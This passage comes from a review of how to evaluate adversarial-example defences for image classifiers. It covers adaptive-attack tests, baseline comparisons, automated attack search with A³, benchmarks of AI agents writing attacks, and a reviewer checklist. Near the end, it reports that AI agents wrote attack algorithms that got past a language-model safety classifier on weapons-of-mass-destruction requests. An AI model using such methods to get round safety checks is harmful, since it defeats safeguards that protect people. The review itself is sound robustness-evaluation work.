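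The test is also useful after a defence has been broken. Four of the improved attacks failed it, including the one on Mixup Inference, so even better attacks on those defences may exist.

Zimmermann and colleagues encourage designers of unusual defences to write their own versions of the test. For the two-layer logit corrector, an evaluator could keep the base classifier and the corrector's hidden layer, and retrain only the corrector's output layer. The planted example would then change the final label. If the evaluator instead retrained the base classifier's last layer and left out the corrector, an attack that ignores the corrector could pass the test.

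### Which baselines to compare with

The first baseline is the base classifier alone, under the strongest attack against it. Yao and colleagues' results show how a weak attack can distort the comparison. They added each of two defences to a robust classifier and a weak one. The first defence combines JPEG compression with a function that distorts the output probabilities, and the second rotates the picture at random. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

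| Base classifier | Added defence | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | None | 60.04 | 60.01 |
| Robust | JPEG and distorted outputs | 60.72 | 60.04 |
| Robust | Random rotation | 49.53 | 41.99 |
| Weak | None | 5.15 | 5.16 |
| Weak | JPEG and distorted outputs | 15.27 | 5.24 |
| Weak | Random rotation | 22.29 | 13.45 |

JPEG compression with distorted outputs seems to add ten points to the weak classifier's score under AutoAttack, but it adds less than a tenth of a point under the stronger search. Random rotation does raise the weak classifier's score, by about eight points, but it lowers the robust one's score by 18. Tramèr and colleagues also found that several defences that claimed to improve on adversarial training were less robust when combined with it than adversarial training alone.

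The second baseline is a current adversarially trained model from RobustBench, for the same dataset, norm and budget. Evaluators should check the leaderboard itself, because copies go out of date. For example, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks* page lists a 28.8 per cent attack success rate for its most robust entry. That is a robust accuracy of 71.2 per cent, four points below the best model in Bunzel's survey.

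The comparison should include clean accuracy and running time, and the attacker should put equal effort into attacking each system compared. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets bias robustness tests. Their benchmark, AttackBench, tests implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them, so an evaluator can choose one known to work well.

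### Can a program design the adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Yao and colleagues replied a year later that experts build these attacks from reusable parts, and a program can search over combinations of them.

The tool A³ first searches for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing their gradients. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination is left. By default it builds a sequence of three attacks this way, and it checks every success on the original network.

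A³ has sometimes found stronger attacks than experts have. For the detector-based defence that failed the unlimited-budget check on every picture, the designers' best attack reduced accuracy to 31.6 per cent, and a sequence of eight attacks found by A³ reduced it to 26.87 per cent. The hand-made attack was stronger against *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, reducing accuracy to zero, while A³ reduced it to 3.07 per cent.

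When A³ fails to break a defence, the result is less informative than when it succeeds. For an adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All, A³ measured a robust accuracy of 63.56 per cent when each attack could spend at most a few seconds on an image. With a limit of 30 seconds, robust accuracy fell to 17.70 per cent, but the search took almost 26 hours instead of three. Yao and colleagues accept that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack.

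AI agents can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, so they are not limited to a fixed list of attack components. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 51 real defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. They split the work into four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step and extend that to a full PGD attack. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to below half its clean accuracy.

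Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on the real defences in the first version of the study. Of the 51 defences, it completed the first step for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many failures came from ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. In other failures, the agent had a gradient but never detected that it pointed in a useless direction.

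In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent of the real defences and 79 per cent of the simplified ones. A combination of agents broke 37 and 87 per cent respectively. The models may have seen published breaks of some of these defences in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not help much in the earlier tests. The success criterion is also lenient, because cutting a defence's accuracy from 90 to 44 per cent counts as a break even if an expert could reduce it to zero.

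*AttackPilot* (2025) describes an agent that improved a PGD attack on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 45.0 to 7.1 per cent by adding momentum and changing settings such as the number of steps. When it tried to turn PGD into a more advanced attack such as C&W, it introduced many bugs and failed.

The newest results concern attacks on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, argued that expert humans still routinely succeeded where automated attacks had failed. Five months later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had written attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. It reported that the best new algorithm, tested against one OpenAI safety model, succeeded on up to 80 per cent of requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with less than 50 per cent for earlier methods. The agents did much worse without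 a library of earlier attacks, which supports Yao and colleagues' view that much of the work is recombining earlier attacks.

"Cannot be automated" is therefore too strong. The image benchmark tested agents from 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so 37 per cent is probably well below what current ones could do. An evaluator should run at least an automated search and an agent. If either breaks the defence, the result stands. If both fail, a person still needs to check that they were optimising the right objective. For example, AutoAttack's losses left out DUCAT's mapping rule, and a faster search with the same omission would also have failed.

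### A checklist for reading a second-stage defence paper

- Find the definition of a successful attack. It should depend only on the final label, or on the final label and rejection if the system can reject pictures.
- List what the attacker doesn't know. If that includes a threshold, a mapping rule or the second stage's weights, the paper has not tested a fully informed attacker.
- Read the formula for the attack's loss. At least one attack should use the second stage's final scores. An attack that uses only the base classifier's loss is oblivious, even if the paper calls it adaptive.
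- Check how the gradient passes through the second stage, and whether the paper tries exact gradients as well as approximate ones.
- Compare the adaptive result with the oblivious one. Accuracy should never be higher under the adaptive attack.
- Look for results with more steps, larger budgets and no budget limit. Accuracy should not rise with the budget, and it should reach zero when there is no limit.
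- For a combined loss, check that the weights include zero and that the attack gets weaker at both ends of the range.
- Check whether the headline figure counts only pictures that survived every attack. If the paper gives separate totals, the lowest is an upper bound.
- For a random defence, look for the number of draws per attack step and for a final score on fresh draws.
- Find the base classifier's robust accuracy under its own strongest attack, and compare the defended system with a current RobustBench model at the same budget.
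- Note the clean accuracy, the running time and the number of test pictures.
- Try to run the code. The AutoAdvExBench team started with 211 papers that had published code, and got the defences from only 46 of them to work.
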